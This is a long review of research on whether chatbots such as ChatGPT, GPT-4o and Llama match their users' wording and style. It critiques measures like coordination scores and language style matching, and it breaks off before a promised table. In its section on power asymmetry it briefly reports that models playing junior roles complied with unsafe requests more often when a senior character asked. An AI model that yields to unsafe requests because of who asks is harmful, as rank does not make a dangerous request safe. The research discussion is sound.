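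Length can also create a gap between ChatGPT and its users, even if both adapt equally. In the worked example, 20 of 100 messages and 60 of 100 replies contained a negation, and both contained one in 16 cases. Suppose the users then answer those replies with the same overlap, so that 20 of their new messages contain a negation and 16 of those answer a reply with one. Of the 60 replies with a negation, 27 per cent are then followed by a message with one. The users' overall rate is 20 per cent, so they score 0.07, while the chatbot scores 0.2. The real scores for negations are 0.081 for users and 0.213 for ChatGPT.

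More generally, let u be the share of users' messages that contain a feature, r the share of replies that contain it, and b the share of pairs of neighbouring turns in which both do. The model's score is (b − ur)/u and the users' score is (b − ur)/r. If b is the same whether the user or the model writes first, the model's score is r/u times the users' score. Longer messages are more likely to contain a given feature, so the side that writes more appears to converge more. In the Ubuntu channel, where both sides write short messages, the people seeking help and those giving it have almost identical scores.

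The same arithmetic makes the finding about users uncertain. Their scores are low partly because ChatGPT's long turns contain most features anyway, so a user who scores the same as a person in DailyDialog may be responding more strongly. Correcting for this requires knowing how often each side uses each feature, but the paper's tables give only the final scores.

### An answer about code has to mention code

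ChatGPT may also repeat a user's nouns because it is answering the question. The most common nouns in the English WildChat sample include "code", "function", "file" and "user", while DailyDialog's include "coffee", "bus" and "ticket". Restricting the list to nouns with synonyms does little to solve this problem, because a synonym may not fit the context. For example, "role" is a synonym of "function", but it can't replace "function" in an answer about programming.

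Program code evidently remained in the text, since the English list includes "import", a Python keyword, and the Turkish list includes "typedef", a C keyword. When a user pastes in a faulty program, ChatGPT often has to return most of it with the error corrected. This could raise the scores for function words too, because "not", "and", "for" and "in" are also Python keywords. ChatGPT likewise repeats most of the user's words when asked to check the spelling of a pasted paragraph.

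A shared topic can produce high scores even when neither side reacts to the other's latest message. Suppose a tenth of all conversations are about programming, and only those contain the word "code". In them, 15 per cent of messages and 50 per cent of replies contain it at random, so a reply is no more likely to contain "code" after a message that does than after one that doesn't.

In this invented example, 5 per cent of all ChatGPT's replies contain the word "code". After a message containing "code", which can only come from a conversation about programming, 50 per cent do. ChatGPT therefore scores 0.50 − 0.05, or 0.45. By the same reasoning, its users score 0.15 − 0.015, or 0.135. These scores are close to the real ones for nouns, 0.442 and 0.141.

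The score subtracts ChatGPT's average rate over the whole sample, which includes conversations about recipes and poems. A better comparison would use its rate within the same conversation, for instance by shuffling the turns, as Romero and colleagues did with presidential debates. A second control would compare turns of similar length. Blevins describes neither control, but WildChat is public, so other researchers could add both.

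Accounting for length has weakened or overturned results like this before, including in the court hearings that Gao and colleagues analysed. Earlier studies had found that people match the language of powerful partners more than that of less powerful ones. Xu, Cole and Reitter (2018), in *Not that much power*, found that this effect vanished or reversed once they accounted for the length of turns.

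### Matching below the quoted human range

Durandard and colleagues used language style matching (LSM), the 0-to-1 formula from the turn-replacement study, but applied it differently. They pooled everything each side wrote in a conversation and compared the two totals across eight classes of function words. They kept only those in English with at least two exchanges and at least 20 words in every turn, which left 29,037 conversations from WildChat.

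GPT-4 averaged 68.2 per cent and GPT-3.5 68.5 per cent. The researchers also analysed 23,411 conversations from another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which covers 25 models. Model averages in that collection ranged from 62.9 per cent for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama to 71.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 2, though only 59 conversations involved Claude 2. Larger models did not score higher.

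For comparison, Durandard and colleagues quote a range of 83 to 94 per cent for most human conversations, and 75 to 88 per cent for texts that are not conversations. These figures come from a 2022 tutorial by James Pennebaker, the psychologist who helped to develop both LIWC and LSM. Durandard and colleagues warn that scores depend on the medium and the situation, and that comparisons work best under carefully controlled conditions, but they still use the range for human conversations to conclude that models fall short.

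Pooling is one reason to distrust the comparison. Suppose two people each write two turns of equal length. The first person uses two articles in the first turn and none in the second, while the partner does the reverse. Their score for articles is 0 when each exchange is scored separately but 1 when the turns are pooled, because each person has used two articles in the same number of words. In DailyDialog, people average only about 0.54 turn by turn, so a researcher who took that figure as the human baseline could conclude, just as unfairly, that ChatGPT's 68 per cent showed strong over-convergence.

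A later experiment by the same team is closer to the turn-by-turn measure. They gave the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 (2024) the opening messages of 100 WildChat conversations and scored its single reply to each. Its replies averaged 56.4 per cent, about the same as people in DailyDialog, although the two studies used slightly different word classes. The apparent shortfall of at least 15 points disappears only because the measure changed.

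Pooled human scores can also fall below the quoted range. *GEMCo* (2026) reports a median of 0.794 for 124 real written exchanges between German counsellors and their clients. The figure is not strictly comparable with the English ones because the word classes were German. Even so, more than half of these pairs scored below 83 per cent, in a setting where one would expect people to pay attention to each other's manner.

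Unequal length lowers the scores further. Suppose a user writes 20 words, including one "not", and gets a 300-word reply with three negations. Negations make up 5 per cent of the message and 1 per cent of the reply, so the pair scores 0.33. To match the user exactly, the reply would need 15 negations, which would read strangely. This problem is rare in telephone conversations and exchanges of brief messages between people.

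The task matters at least as much. Durandard and colleagues asked models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to continue 571 excerpts from novels. The models scored between 77 and 82 per cent, much higher than models in real chats. The small Llama 3 that averaged 56.4 per cent on WildChat messages reached 79.1 per cent on a sample of the novels. A story and its continuation are both narrative prose, whereas a request and its answer serve different purposes. For example, a user writes "can you fix my essay", and the assistant explains how to fix it.

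### How both verdicts can come from the same logs

The two measures rank word classes in opposite orders. On LSM, Durandard and colleagues found that models almost always scored highest on prepositions and lowest on negations. On the coordination score, ChatGPT's English replies score lowest on prepositions and highest on negations.

Rarity can explain both patterns. Prepositions make up a fairly steady share of most English prose, so any two texts have similar rates and a high LSM score. But nearly every long reply contains one, so the coordination score can hardly rise. Negations are rare enough that one or two more can drastically change a short message's rate, which lowers LSM. They are also rare enough that whether a reply contains one can depend on the message, which raises the coordination score. In the exchange with one "not" in 20 words and three negations in 300, LSM is only 0.33,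 while the coordination score counts the reply as containing a negation and ignores the difference in rates.

Litterer and colleagues class LSM as a measure of proximity, or how close two speakers' rates of using a feature are, and the coordination score as a measure of synchrony, or whether one speaker's use of a feature rises and falls with the other's. Suppose pronouns fall from 12 to 6 per cent of a user's words between one message and the next, and from 4 to 2 per cent of the model's. The model has halved its rate along with the user, but its LSM score is only 0.5 both times.

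The two findings are consistent, because ChatGPT can have its own style, far from the typical user's, and still shift with each user. Neither study shows how much a person giving the same long answers would shift.

### Raising the score word by word

Durandard and colleagues regard low matching as a defect and tried to correct it. They tested three methods on the small Llama 3, with 100 prompts each from WildChat, the novels and UltraChat, a collection of conversations between two copies of ChatGPT. In the first, they explained LSM to the model and told it to use function words at the same rates as the prompt. In the second, they told it to play a supportive character with slightly low self-esteem who mimics other people and seeks agreement.

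The third, logit-constrained generation, changes the decoding instead. Before a model picks its next token, it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The new method adjusts the logits in between. At each step, a program works out what share of the reply so far belongs to a word class, such as articles, and compares it with the share in the user's prompt:

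d = (target share − current share) / (target share + current share)

It then adds 30 × tanh(αd) to the logit of every token in that class. The tanh function keeps the adjustment between −30 and +30, and the researchers set α so that the adjustment nearly reaches those limits when d is 1 or −1. If articles are scarcer than in the prompt, d is positive and articles become more likely, while if there are too many, they become less likely.

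The adjustment is strong. If articles make up 8 per cent of the prompt and 6 per cent of the reply so far, d is 0.14 and the program adds almost 11 to the logits of articles. This multiplies an article's probability, relative to that of a word whose logit stays the same, by about 50,000. The adjustment shrinks to zero as the share of articles in the reply approaches the target.

| Method | WildChat | UltraChat | Novels | Average LSM (%) |
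|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 56.4 | 57.4 | 79.1 | 64.4 |
| Instruction to match the rates | 60.0 | 62.5 | 79.1 | 67.2 |
| Supportive character | 59.8 | 60.3 | 79.6 | 66.7 |
| Logit-constrained generation | 61.1 | 66.7 | 85.3 | 71.1 |

Changing the decoding raised the average by 6.7 points, more than twice as much as either instruction. The gain was smallest on WildChat, perhaps because short messages often contain no words from a given class, such as negations. If the user's message has no negations, a single "not" in the reply lowers the negation score to almost zero, and the program can react only after the word has appeared.

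The researchers checked fluency with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to another language model, here OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Average perplexity was 20.1 with and without the method. But the method lowered perplexity from 42.9 to 36.0 on WildChat and raised it from 8.5 to 14.9 on UltraChat, where it had raised LSM most. Nobody asked people to read the replies, so it is unclear whether users would notice the matching or find the prose odd.

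The experiment shows that a company could make a finished model match its users more, or less, without retraining it. A high or low score is therefore weak evidence about what a model learned in training. But the experiment's decoding rule was designed to use the user's word rates, which ordinary decoding settings do not use. The researchers also had the unmodified model pick the most likely token each time and did not compare other settings, so the result does not show how much the usual settings contribute to convergence.

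### Comparing each turn with a stranger's

The Chen study of 2026 avoids some of these problems. It used 1,319 English WildChat conversations of at least five exchanges with GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. The study compared each turn with the one it answered and with a random turn by the same kind of speaker, human or model, from a different conversation. The difference between the two similarities measures how much more similar a turn is to its own partner's than to a stranger's.

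For each turn, they calculated the rates of ten classes of function words and compared them using cosine similarity. This measure is 1 when two turns use the classes in the same proportions, even if one turn has far more function words. The gap averaged 0.068 for GPT-4o's replies and 0.037 for users' messages. These happen to be almost the same as Blevins's function-word averages, but those are differences in probability, not cosine similarity.

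GPT-4o's replies were more similar to the user's previous message than to the user's next one. This asymmetry is harder to dismiss than the one in the coordination scores, because cosine similarity is the same whichever text comes first. The conversation's topic and the difference in length between user and model should therefore affect both comparisons equally. Something about the user's latest message affected the reply more than the reply affected the user's next message.

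Part of that effect may still come from the task. For example, a user pastes in a paragraph, gets an edited version back, and then writes "thanks, now make it shorter", which resembles neither version. The random turns also came from conversations on any topic, so both gaps partly reflect shared subject matter. The users' gap was 0.055 in conversations about code and 0.018 in the large group that fitted none of the researchers' topic categories.

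The model's first reply was closer to the user's opening message than to a stranger's by 0.171. This gap was two and a half times the average for later replies, where it stayed level. Chen and colleagues describe the model's adaptation as front-loaded, and suggest that hidden instructions or stored information about the user may add to it. Users also usually set out the task and supply any text to work on in their opening message. Durandard and colleagues found a similar pattern with LSM, which fell from the first exchange to the second and then showed no consistent change.

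Users moved the other way. Their gap grew by about 0.004 per turn over ten turns, and only two word classes, "I" words and "you" words, contributed significantly. The growth was small and far from universal, since similarity rose in 50.2 per cent of conversations, and it was no longer significant without the first turn. In an older set of 499 conversations with GPT-3.5, the increase was the same size but not significant.

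Chen and colleagues suggest that users gradually adopt the model's style, which includes few "I" words. Users did say "I" less as conversations went on, but so did people in the recorded telephone calls. A general drift towards GPT-4o's usual style would also bring users closer to its replies in other people's conversations, so it cannot by itself explain the widening gap. The cause must be specific to each conversation. The gap grew most in the unclassified group, which includes role-play, translation and casual chat, and did not grow in conversations about code.

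One study appears to contradict the finding that models do not converge further over time. Chang and Wang, in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry* (2025), analysed conversations between people from many countries and models including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They scored LSM on 112 categories, covering emotions and topics as well as function words, and reported that users and models grew more alike in 58 of the 98 categories with significant results. However, they counted a category as converging if its trend was higher than the average trend across all categories. Roughly half of the categories would be above average whether overall similarity was rising, falling or staying the same. They also did not compare real partners with random ones.

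### Closer in meaning than in style

*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a far larger study presented in August 2026, examined both meaning and style in 148,484 conversations between people and AI systems in mainland China and Hong Kong. About 77 per cent of the conversations converged in meaning, while about 57 per cent diverged in style. The AI systems did more of the accommodating, as in WildChat. Two people who stay on one subject would also converge in meaning, and the study's abstract reports no human baseline, so these percentages do not show that the systems converged more than people would.

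This split fits the WildChat results. ChatGPT's lead is by far the largest on nouns, which convey what a conversation is about, and its LSM scores are consistent with a model that adopts the user's topic but keeps much of its own style. Both measures show some link between its wording and the user's, but neither shows a steady increase over a conversation. The random-partner comparison also shows that the model responds to the user's latest wording more than the user responds to the model's.

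None of this shows that ChatGPT imitates its users more than a person would in its place. To test that, researchers could ask people to answer a sample of the same WildChat messages with replies as long as ChatGPT's, then score how closely each set of replies matches the messages.

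## Models talking to models, compared with recorded telephone calls

In the ChatGPT logs and the borrowed dialogues, one side of every exchange was human, but other researchers have had models write both sides. Simulated conversations would save psychologists from having to recruit speakers and transcribe their speech, but only if models talk like people.

Two studies compared conversations between models with Switchboard, a collection of recorded American telephone calls in which people discussed a set topic, usually with a stranger. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* (Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Claude matched their partners far more than people do. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (Kandra, Demberg and Koller, 2025) found that GPT-4o adapted its grammar about as much as people do.

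### Two hundred calls from each set-up

Mayor and colleagues sampled 200 Switchboard calls and had models generate a matching conversation for each. The prompt gave the topic and the speakers' gender, age and education, and told the model to act like a person talking on the telephone with a stranger. The researchers used two prompts each for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also tested two open models. Vicuna is based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Wayfarer, a role-playing model, is based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

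GPT-4 and Claude wrote one turn per request, alternating between the two speakers, for up to 50 turns. Vicuna and Wayfarer could not follow this procedure, so they wrote each conversation in one go, like a script.

To score the calls, the researchers used a program called ALIGN, which compares each turn with the next. For lexical alignment, it counts the two-word and three-word phrases in each turn and calculates the cosine similarity of the counts. For syntactic alignment, it does the same with parts of speech, so "the old dog" matches "a red car". For conceptual alignment, it represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words with related meanings, then combines the lists in each turn and compares the results. A reply about puppies to a remark about dogs can therefore score highly without repeating a word.

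The table shows the average for the first five pairs of turns on the call's main topic, followed by the average for the next five.

| Speakers | Words per turn | Conceptual | Syntactic | Lexical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | 0.57, 0.55 | 0.16, 0.14 | 0.03, 0.03 |
| Vicuna | 17 | 0.57, 0.55 | 0.14, 0.15 | 0.05, 0.04 |
| Wayfarer | 19 | 0.62, 0.61 | 0.18, 0.17 | 0.03, 0.02 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 53 | 0.80, 0.83 | 0.28, 0.33 | 0.08, 0.10 |
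| GPT-4, fuller prompt | 56 | 0.78, 0.81 | 0.30, 0.35 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| Claude, told to use "oh" and "uh-huh" | 78 | 0.84, 0.86 | 0.34, 0.37 | 0.05, 0.06 |
| Claude, told to vary its turns | 84 | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.36, 0.40 | 0.04, 0.04 |

GPT-4 and Claude scored well above people on concepts and grammar from the start. Their scores rose as the conversation went on, while people's did not. Vicuna and Wayfarer stayed close to the human scores.

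The syntactic scores also follow the length of the turns almost perfectly. Long turns raise cosine similarity even between speakers who ignore each other, because each turn contains more of the patterns that are common in English. Suppose there were K equally common pairs of parts of speech and each turn contained n of them at random. The average similarity would be roughly

n / (K + n − 1)

If K is 100, two 14-word turns, with 13 pairs each, will score about 0.12, two 53-word turns about 0.34, and two 84-word turns about 0.46. Real pairs are not equally common, so these figures show only the direction of the effect, but the increase is larger than the one between people and models in the table. Longer turns also tend to raise conceptual scores, because the combined meaning of many words tends towards an average.

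Vicuna and Wayfarer may therefore have come close to the human level because they wrote short turns. They were also trained differently from GPT-4 and Claude and, unlike them, wrote whole conversations at once, so the experiment cannot separate these possible causes. The rise during the calls is harder to attribute to turn length, but the published averages do not show whether the models' turns grew longer over a conversation.

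### "Absolutely", "oh" and the missing "uh-huh"

Mayor and colleagues attribute much of the matching to how readily the models agreed. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 opened 24 per cent of its turns with "absolutely" and used "I couldn't agree more" in another 7.5 per cent. All the models also asked more questions than people did, and often handed over the turn in the same way each time.

Claude opened 77 per cent of its turns with "oh" when the prompt told it to use "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh" to sound natural. At that rate, two speakers choosing their opening words independently would both begin with "oh" in 59 per cent of neighbouring pairs of turns.

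People said "uh-huh" about once every hundred words, usually as a whole turn while the other person kept talking. Four of the six sets of model calls contained practically none. In the other two, GPT-4 with the fuller prompt and Claude when told to use it said "uh-huh" about once every 700 to 800 words, and often continued straight into a long contribution of their own. ALIGN removes turns of fewer than three words, so its scores don't reflect this difference.

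The models' greetings and farewells were also more uniform and more effusive than people's. Nearly every model call included "how are you", compared with fewer than 30 per cent of human calls. Some models playing strangers ended the call by arranging to talk again.

### Which transcripts seemed human

In a second study, Mayor and colleagues asked 741 people to read four turns from a call and decide whether humans or bots had produced them. Readers judged 44 per cent of the human extracts and 38 per cent of the model extracts to be human, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only 29 per cent thought real people's opening turns were human.

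Longer extracts made the task easier. Another 340 people read at least 400 words and could earn a pound for a correct answer. They judged human extracts to be human 64 per cent of the time and model extracts 29 per cent of the time.

The models with alignment scores closest to the human level were the least likely to be taken for human. Readers judged Wayfarer's long extracts to be human 16 per cent of the time and Vicuna's 18 per cent. Claude did best, at 48 per cent, when its prompt told it to vary its turns, although those calls had the longest turns and the highest syntactic alignment. Each set contributed only four or five long extracts, so one unusual transcript could change its result considerably. Even so, the study gives no evidence that lowering alignment to the human level would make a conversation seem more human.

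### Adaptation across the halves of a conversation

Kandra and colleagues measured a slower kind of adaptation. They instructed two models, GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, to play 17 characters with different styles. One character used poetic, image-rich sentences, for example, and another was hesitant and left thoughts unfinished. Each character talked to every other about what makes a good day, which produced 136 conversations per model. For comparison, the researchers used 650 Switchboard calls between people.

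They split each conversation in half, leaving out the middle 2 per cent to exclude immediate echoes. They then listed the grammatical rules each speaker used. For example, "gave the boy the book" follows the rule that two noun phrases can follow a verb.

When a speaker used this rule in the second half of a conversation, the researchers checked whether the partner had used it in the first half. For comparison, they also checked whether a random speaker from a different conversation had used it in the first half of that conversation.

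They combined these checks in a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of finding the rule. The regression controlled for how common the rule was and how many different rules the earlier speaker had used. Its same-conversation coefficient measures how much the odds rise when the earlier speaker is the partner. For humans the coefficient was 0.228, which means the odds were 26 per cent higher (e^0.228 ≈ 1.26).

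The last two columns of the next table convert the regression's results into probabilities for a rule of average frequency.

| Speakers | Same-conversation coefficient | Increase in odds | Stranger had used the rule | Partner had used the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.228 | 26% | 5.1% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 22% | 11.6% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3 | 0.505 | 66% | 11.8% | 18.1% |

GPT-4o's coefficient is close to the human one, but the estimate is imprecise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.31, which is from less than half the human figure to about a third above it.

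Llama 3 adapted more than people did. Its coefficient is 0.505 in the paper's table and 0.364 in the text. The higher figure is consistent with the standard error and test statistic printed beside it, but both figures exceed the human coefficient. The paper's conclusion that both models adapt about as much as people do therefore fits GPT-4o better than Llama 3.

When the earlier speaker is the partner rather than a stranger, the probability of sharing a rule rises by 2.2 percentage points for GPT-4o and 1.2 for people. The rise is larger for GPT-4o, even though its increase in odds is slightly smaller, because its characters already shared many more rules with strangers. This does not establish that GPT-4o over-converges, since an average rule in one collection may not be equivalent to an average rule in the other. The similar increases in odds also do not establish that it behaves like people.

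The researchers also generated 520 conversations per model between a "smooth and reassuring" character and an "analytical and precise" one. The two characters' grammar grew steadily more alike from one 200-word stretch to the next. However, both could have been drifting back to the model's usual style as the conversation moved away from the opening instructions. Researchers could check for this by giving one character partners with different styles and seeing whether its grammar moved towards each of them.

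### Why the results differ

The most important difference is what each study counts as adaptation. Mayor and colleagues compared real pairs of model turns with real pairs of human turns, so their scores include any habits the two model speakers already shared. Kandra and colleagues compared partners with strangers from the same collection, which removes most of the effect of shared habits and reduces the effect of long turns, since the strangers write long turns too.

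Shared habits can account for much of the similarity between copies of a model. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, tested this with GPT-5, released in August 2025. Two copies played a game in which one described an abstract shape and the other picked it out from a set of 20. The researchers also built artificial pairs from players who had described the same shape at a similar stage of different games. Copies of GPT-5 used almost the same words whether or not they had played together. Human partners used more similar words than artificial pairs of humans did, and the gap grew as they played.

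The human players also shortened their descriptions as they settled on names, as the theory of conceptual pacts predicts. GPT-5 kept giving full descriptions, so two copies playing together used about 129 words per round, compared with about 21 for people. The copies could identify the shapes without negotiating names because both tended to describe them the same way. Mayor and colleagues have published their simulated telephone calls, so researchers could apply the same test to them by pairing turns from different calls on the same topic.

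How much models appear to imitate can depend heavily on the measure, even within a single set of replies. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) reanalyzed the DailyDialog replies generated by Blevins and colleagues. It found that all eight instruction-tuned models repeated more grammatical rules from the preceding turn than the original speakers did, but also shared more rules with unrelated turns than base models did. Their replies contained more grammatical structure, which gave them more chances to match any turn.

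When Eberstadt held the number of rules in a reply constant, five of the eight instruction-tuned models still repeated more than people, with odds 18 to 69 per cent higher. The three larger Gemma models did not, so the title's claim that instruction-tuned models show no more of this reuse than people is true only of those three. Base models were close to the human level before the adjustment, but their odds were 2.0 to 2.5 times as high as people's after it. Neither the adjusted nor the unadjusted comparison is simply the correct one, because a reply's length is part of how a model responds.

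The comparison also depends on how far apart the turns are. In Healey and colleagues' recordings, people repeated grammar less than chance in the next turn, but Kandra and colleagues found that people repeated it more than chance across the two halves of a call. A model that repeated grammar slightly more than chance at both distances could therefore exceed people from one turn to the next and match them across the two halves of a call.

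The speakers' instructions also differed. In the simulated telephone calls, only details such as age and education distinguished the speakers, so both could use the model's ordinary style from the first turn. The 17 characters began with different styles, which gave them room to converge, but their instructions stayed in place and may have kept their styles different. A model that followed its instructions closely would get a lower adaptation score.

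In the second comparison, shared topics may have raised the coefficient for people. Switchboard topics varied from call to call, so partners shared a topic but random strangers usually did not, which was also true in the ChatGPT logs. The models' conversations all had the same topic, so sharing one could not raise their coefficient.

The purpose of a conversation can also change how similar the speakers are. *Large Language Model Discourse Dynamics* (Chaiyakul, Rosen and Dale, 2025) describes conversations in which models had to debate a question, explain an answer or reach a decision together. A simple classifier that used only the pattern of similarity in meaning identified the task in 63 per cent of conversations by Gemini 1.5 Flash and 48 per cent by GPT-4o mini, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. The study did not test people. Friendly calls and talks about good days give speakers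 little reason to disagree, so neither of the studies that used them shows how closely the same models would match each other in an argument.

### From a simulated partner to a real user

Conversations between models can show that a model adapts without being told to. Kandra and colleagues, for example, never instructed the characters in their experiment to match each other. But these conversations give a poor estimate of how far a model would adapt to a user, because two models can reinforce each other's habits in a way that a person might not.

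Twelve of the 136 GPT-4o conversations ended in a loop of short, repetitive turns. In one, the speakers kept saying goodbye, with lines such as "Till next time!" and "See you soon!" In another, a character and a copy of itself kept agreeing about the importance of action. A human caller would probably have ended the call instead. Kandra and colleagues excluded loops from the analysis, which removed some of the most extreme matching.

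Even when a conversation doesn't loop, a model partner does not write like a typical user. In *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models, most from 2024, a user's first message and the chatbot's reply from WildChat, and asked them to write the user's next message or end the conversation. The researchers tried 46 prompts on 2,000 English conversations and compared the results with the real messages on 21 features, including length, punctuation, grammar and politeness.

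The models' messages resembled the real ones only weakly, partly because nobody can reliably guess what a stranger will write next. When twelve of the researchers tried the same task, they did no better than the models on vocabulary, meaning or style, though their grammar was closer to that of the real messages. Giving the models more of the conversation, up to ten turns, did not improve their performance.

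In a larger test with 100,000 conversations, the simulations were most accurate when the real user's first message was polite, long and free of typing errors. Ivey and colleagues conclude that the models have their own style and mainly simulate users well when those users already write that way. A model and a simulated user could therefore write alike because the simulated user writes like a model, without either adapting to the other.

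The models also often continued conversations past the point where people stopped. Real users left after the chatbot's first reply in 62 per cent of the 2,000 conversations, but the models ended only 1 to 13 per cent of them. This difference matters for any measure of change over time.

Researchers who test AI agents on simulated customers have found similar problems. *SimulatorArena* (2025) describes simulated users as too wordy and polite, and *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) found them more polite and less confrontational than real customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), AI agents completed 63.6 per cent of customer-service tasks with real people, but up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. The simulated customers gave all the relevant information at once and never became truly frustrated.

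Newer general-purpose models still have this difficulty. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) had GPT-5 reconstruct the last user message in 998 WildChat conversations. Another model rated how much each message sounded like a user, giving the real ones an average of 4.07 out of 5 and GPT-5's versions 2.94. The largest gap was in the pacing of information.

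Special training can make a simulated user's writing much less tidy. *TRACER* (2026) reports that between 93.8 and 98.8 per cent of samples from Gemini and Doubao models lacked human imperfections such as typing errors, fillers and unfinished sentences, compared with 3.0 per cent of samples from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate customers. A chatbot paired with such a simulator would at least be responding to writing unlike its own, so researchers could see whether it adopts the fragments and misspellings.

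## Do models adapt to the right people? Status, children and shared names

People adapt differently to different partners. A junior lawyer may pick up a judge's phrasing while the judge does not pick up hers, and she will speak differently again to her two-year-old. Learning these norms means learning when and to whom to adapt, so a model that converges as much as people do on average could still adapt to the wrong partners.

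Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, draw on the philosophy of language to list eleven things that a conversational AI should do. For example, it should keep track of what both sides take for granted, and work out or ask who the audience is and which norms apply. They argue that training makes this harder by fixing a model's manner in advance. A professor can joke about herself at a conference dinner and be formal in her keynote, but developers train a model to follow one set of values with everybody. Their argument is theoretical and uses invented examples, but experiments on status, children and shared names are relevant to it.

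### Who adapts to whom in a hierarchy

If people converge to win approval, those with less power should converge more. *Echoes of Power* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Lee and colleagues, 2011) tested this with the coordination score on 50,389 exchanges from the US Supreme Court and 240,436 between Wikipedia editors. Lawyers coordinated more with Justices than Justices did with lawyers, and more with the Chief Justice than with the other Justices. Lawyers also coordinated more with Justices who later voted against them, whom they had more need to persuade.

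Wikipedia editors likewise coordinated more with administrators, who can delete pages and block other editors. But contrary to the prediction, the administrators coordinated more than ordinary editors did. They had already done so before their promotion, so the researchers compared the same people before and after. They coordinated less once promoted, and other editors coordinated more with them. The largest change came in the second month.

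This human pattern is less secure than it looks, since it did not survive Xu and colleagues' correction for turn length.

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) tested six models from 2024 and 2025 for similar effects. The models played a senior and a junior person in 14 pairs of jobs, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. Three annotators judged 96.5 per cent of the character pairs to be unequal in status.

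In human groups, leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than other members. Four of the six models showed the same pattern in 576 conversations about a shared task, though the gap was sizeable only in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. Each cell of the table gives the junior speaker's figure, followed by the senior speaker's.

| Model | "I" words (%) | "We" words (%) | Coordination (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
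| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 2.08, 2.02 | 3.91, 4.07 | 7.1, 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 2.48, 2.39 | 4.13, 4.30 | 7.1, 6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.23, 0.23 | 0.80, 0.79 | 7.1, 7.0 |
| Phi | 0.35, 0.36 | 1.30, 1.34 | 6.6, 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.32, 1.66 | 2.94, 3.66 | 4.0, 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.15, 0.77 | 3.15, 3.71 | 4.2, 4.0 |

The last column comes from another 1,270 conversations and uses a different measure from *Echoes of Power*. The researchers first measured how often each role used eight classes of function words when talking to equals. Suppose pronouns make up 1 per cent of a principal's words to other principals and 4 per cent of a teacher's words to other teachers. When the two talk to each other, each earns a point if their pronoun rate is closer to the other's usual rate than to their own.

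The junior speakers scored 0.1 to 0.7 higher than the senior speakers, and none of these differences was statistically significant. If only the junior speakers had adapted, and had done so completely, they would have scored 8 and the senior speakers 0. In all six comparisons the junior speakers adapted more, as they do among people. This would happen by chance once in 64 times if the results were independent, but they may not be, because the models all played the same roles.

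The scores are also hard to interpret because a model that wrote both characters in exactly the same style would get the same totals as one that coordinated weakly. Suppose pronouns make up 3 per cent of both the principal's and the teacher's words. The principal earns a point and the teacher does not. Two speakers with identical rates always earn one point between them for each word class, so their totals add up to 8. GPT-4.1's totals add up to 7.9 and GPT-5's to 8.2. Vijjini and colleagues interpret these as weak coordination and suggest that training for neutral, concise answers may be the cause.

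For the other models, the two speakers' totals add up to between 12.6 and 14.1. That is possible only if both speakers earned the point on at least four or five of the eight word classes, where the principal sounded more like a teacher and the teacher more like a principal. Taken literally, these scores mean that the characters swapped styles rather than becoming more alike.

Rank had a more consistent effect on what the models agreed to. GPT-5's characters changed their minds in 18.2 per cent of conversations with a senior persuader and 15.7 per cent with a junior one. GPT-4.1's characters complied with 9.8 per cent of unsafe requests from seniors and 6.1 per cent from juniors. All six models yielded more often to seniors on both tests. However, another copy of GPT-5 judged the outcomes, and human annotators disagreed with it in about a fifth of the cases they checked, so differences of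 two or three percentage points are uncertain.

Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence chatbots adopt human power dynamics and social biases in conversations*, quotes Vijjini as saying that a chatbot cast as the boss "starts talking like a boss". That describes the GPT models' pronouns well. But a model can choose between "we" and "I" based on its own role, which the instructions state. To adapt by rank, it must also respond to how the other person talks.

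Instructions can make a model show more of the asymmetry found in people. When Vijjini and colleagues added a definition of coordination to the smaller Llama's instructions, the gap between junior and senior speakers rose from 0.4 to between 1.2 and 1.4. The gap grew whether they asked for a high degree of the effect, a low degree or none. The same instructions left Qwen's gap near zero.

### Talking to small children

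Parents repeat their children's words and restate their faulty sentences correctly, and how closely a parent aligns with a child predicts how well the child's language develops. *Aligning to Adults Is Easy, Aligning to Children Is Hard* (French, D'Mello and von der Wense, 2024) tested whether language models adjust in a similar way, using GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2, all from 2023.

They took 10,000 extracts from the Switchboard calls and 10,000 from recordings of caregivers with children between two and three and a half. Each model read 35 lines and wrote the next one, at about the length of the real reply. The researchers also shuffled each model's replies between conversations to find its own chance level. Matching the length and shuffling the replies are two of the controls that the studies of ChatGPT logs lacked.

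With adults, both Llama models aligned more than people did in grammar, vocabulary and meaning. GPT-3.5 was close to people on grammar, lower on vocabulary and higher on meaning. With children, all three models scored below the real parents on all of these measures. French and colleagues conclude that the models align to a similar degree whatever the audience.

Subtracting the chance levels leads to a different conclusion. The next table shows how far each score exceeded its own shuffled baseline.

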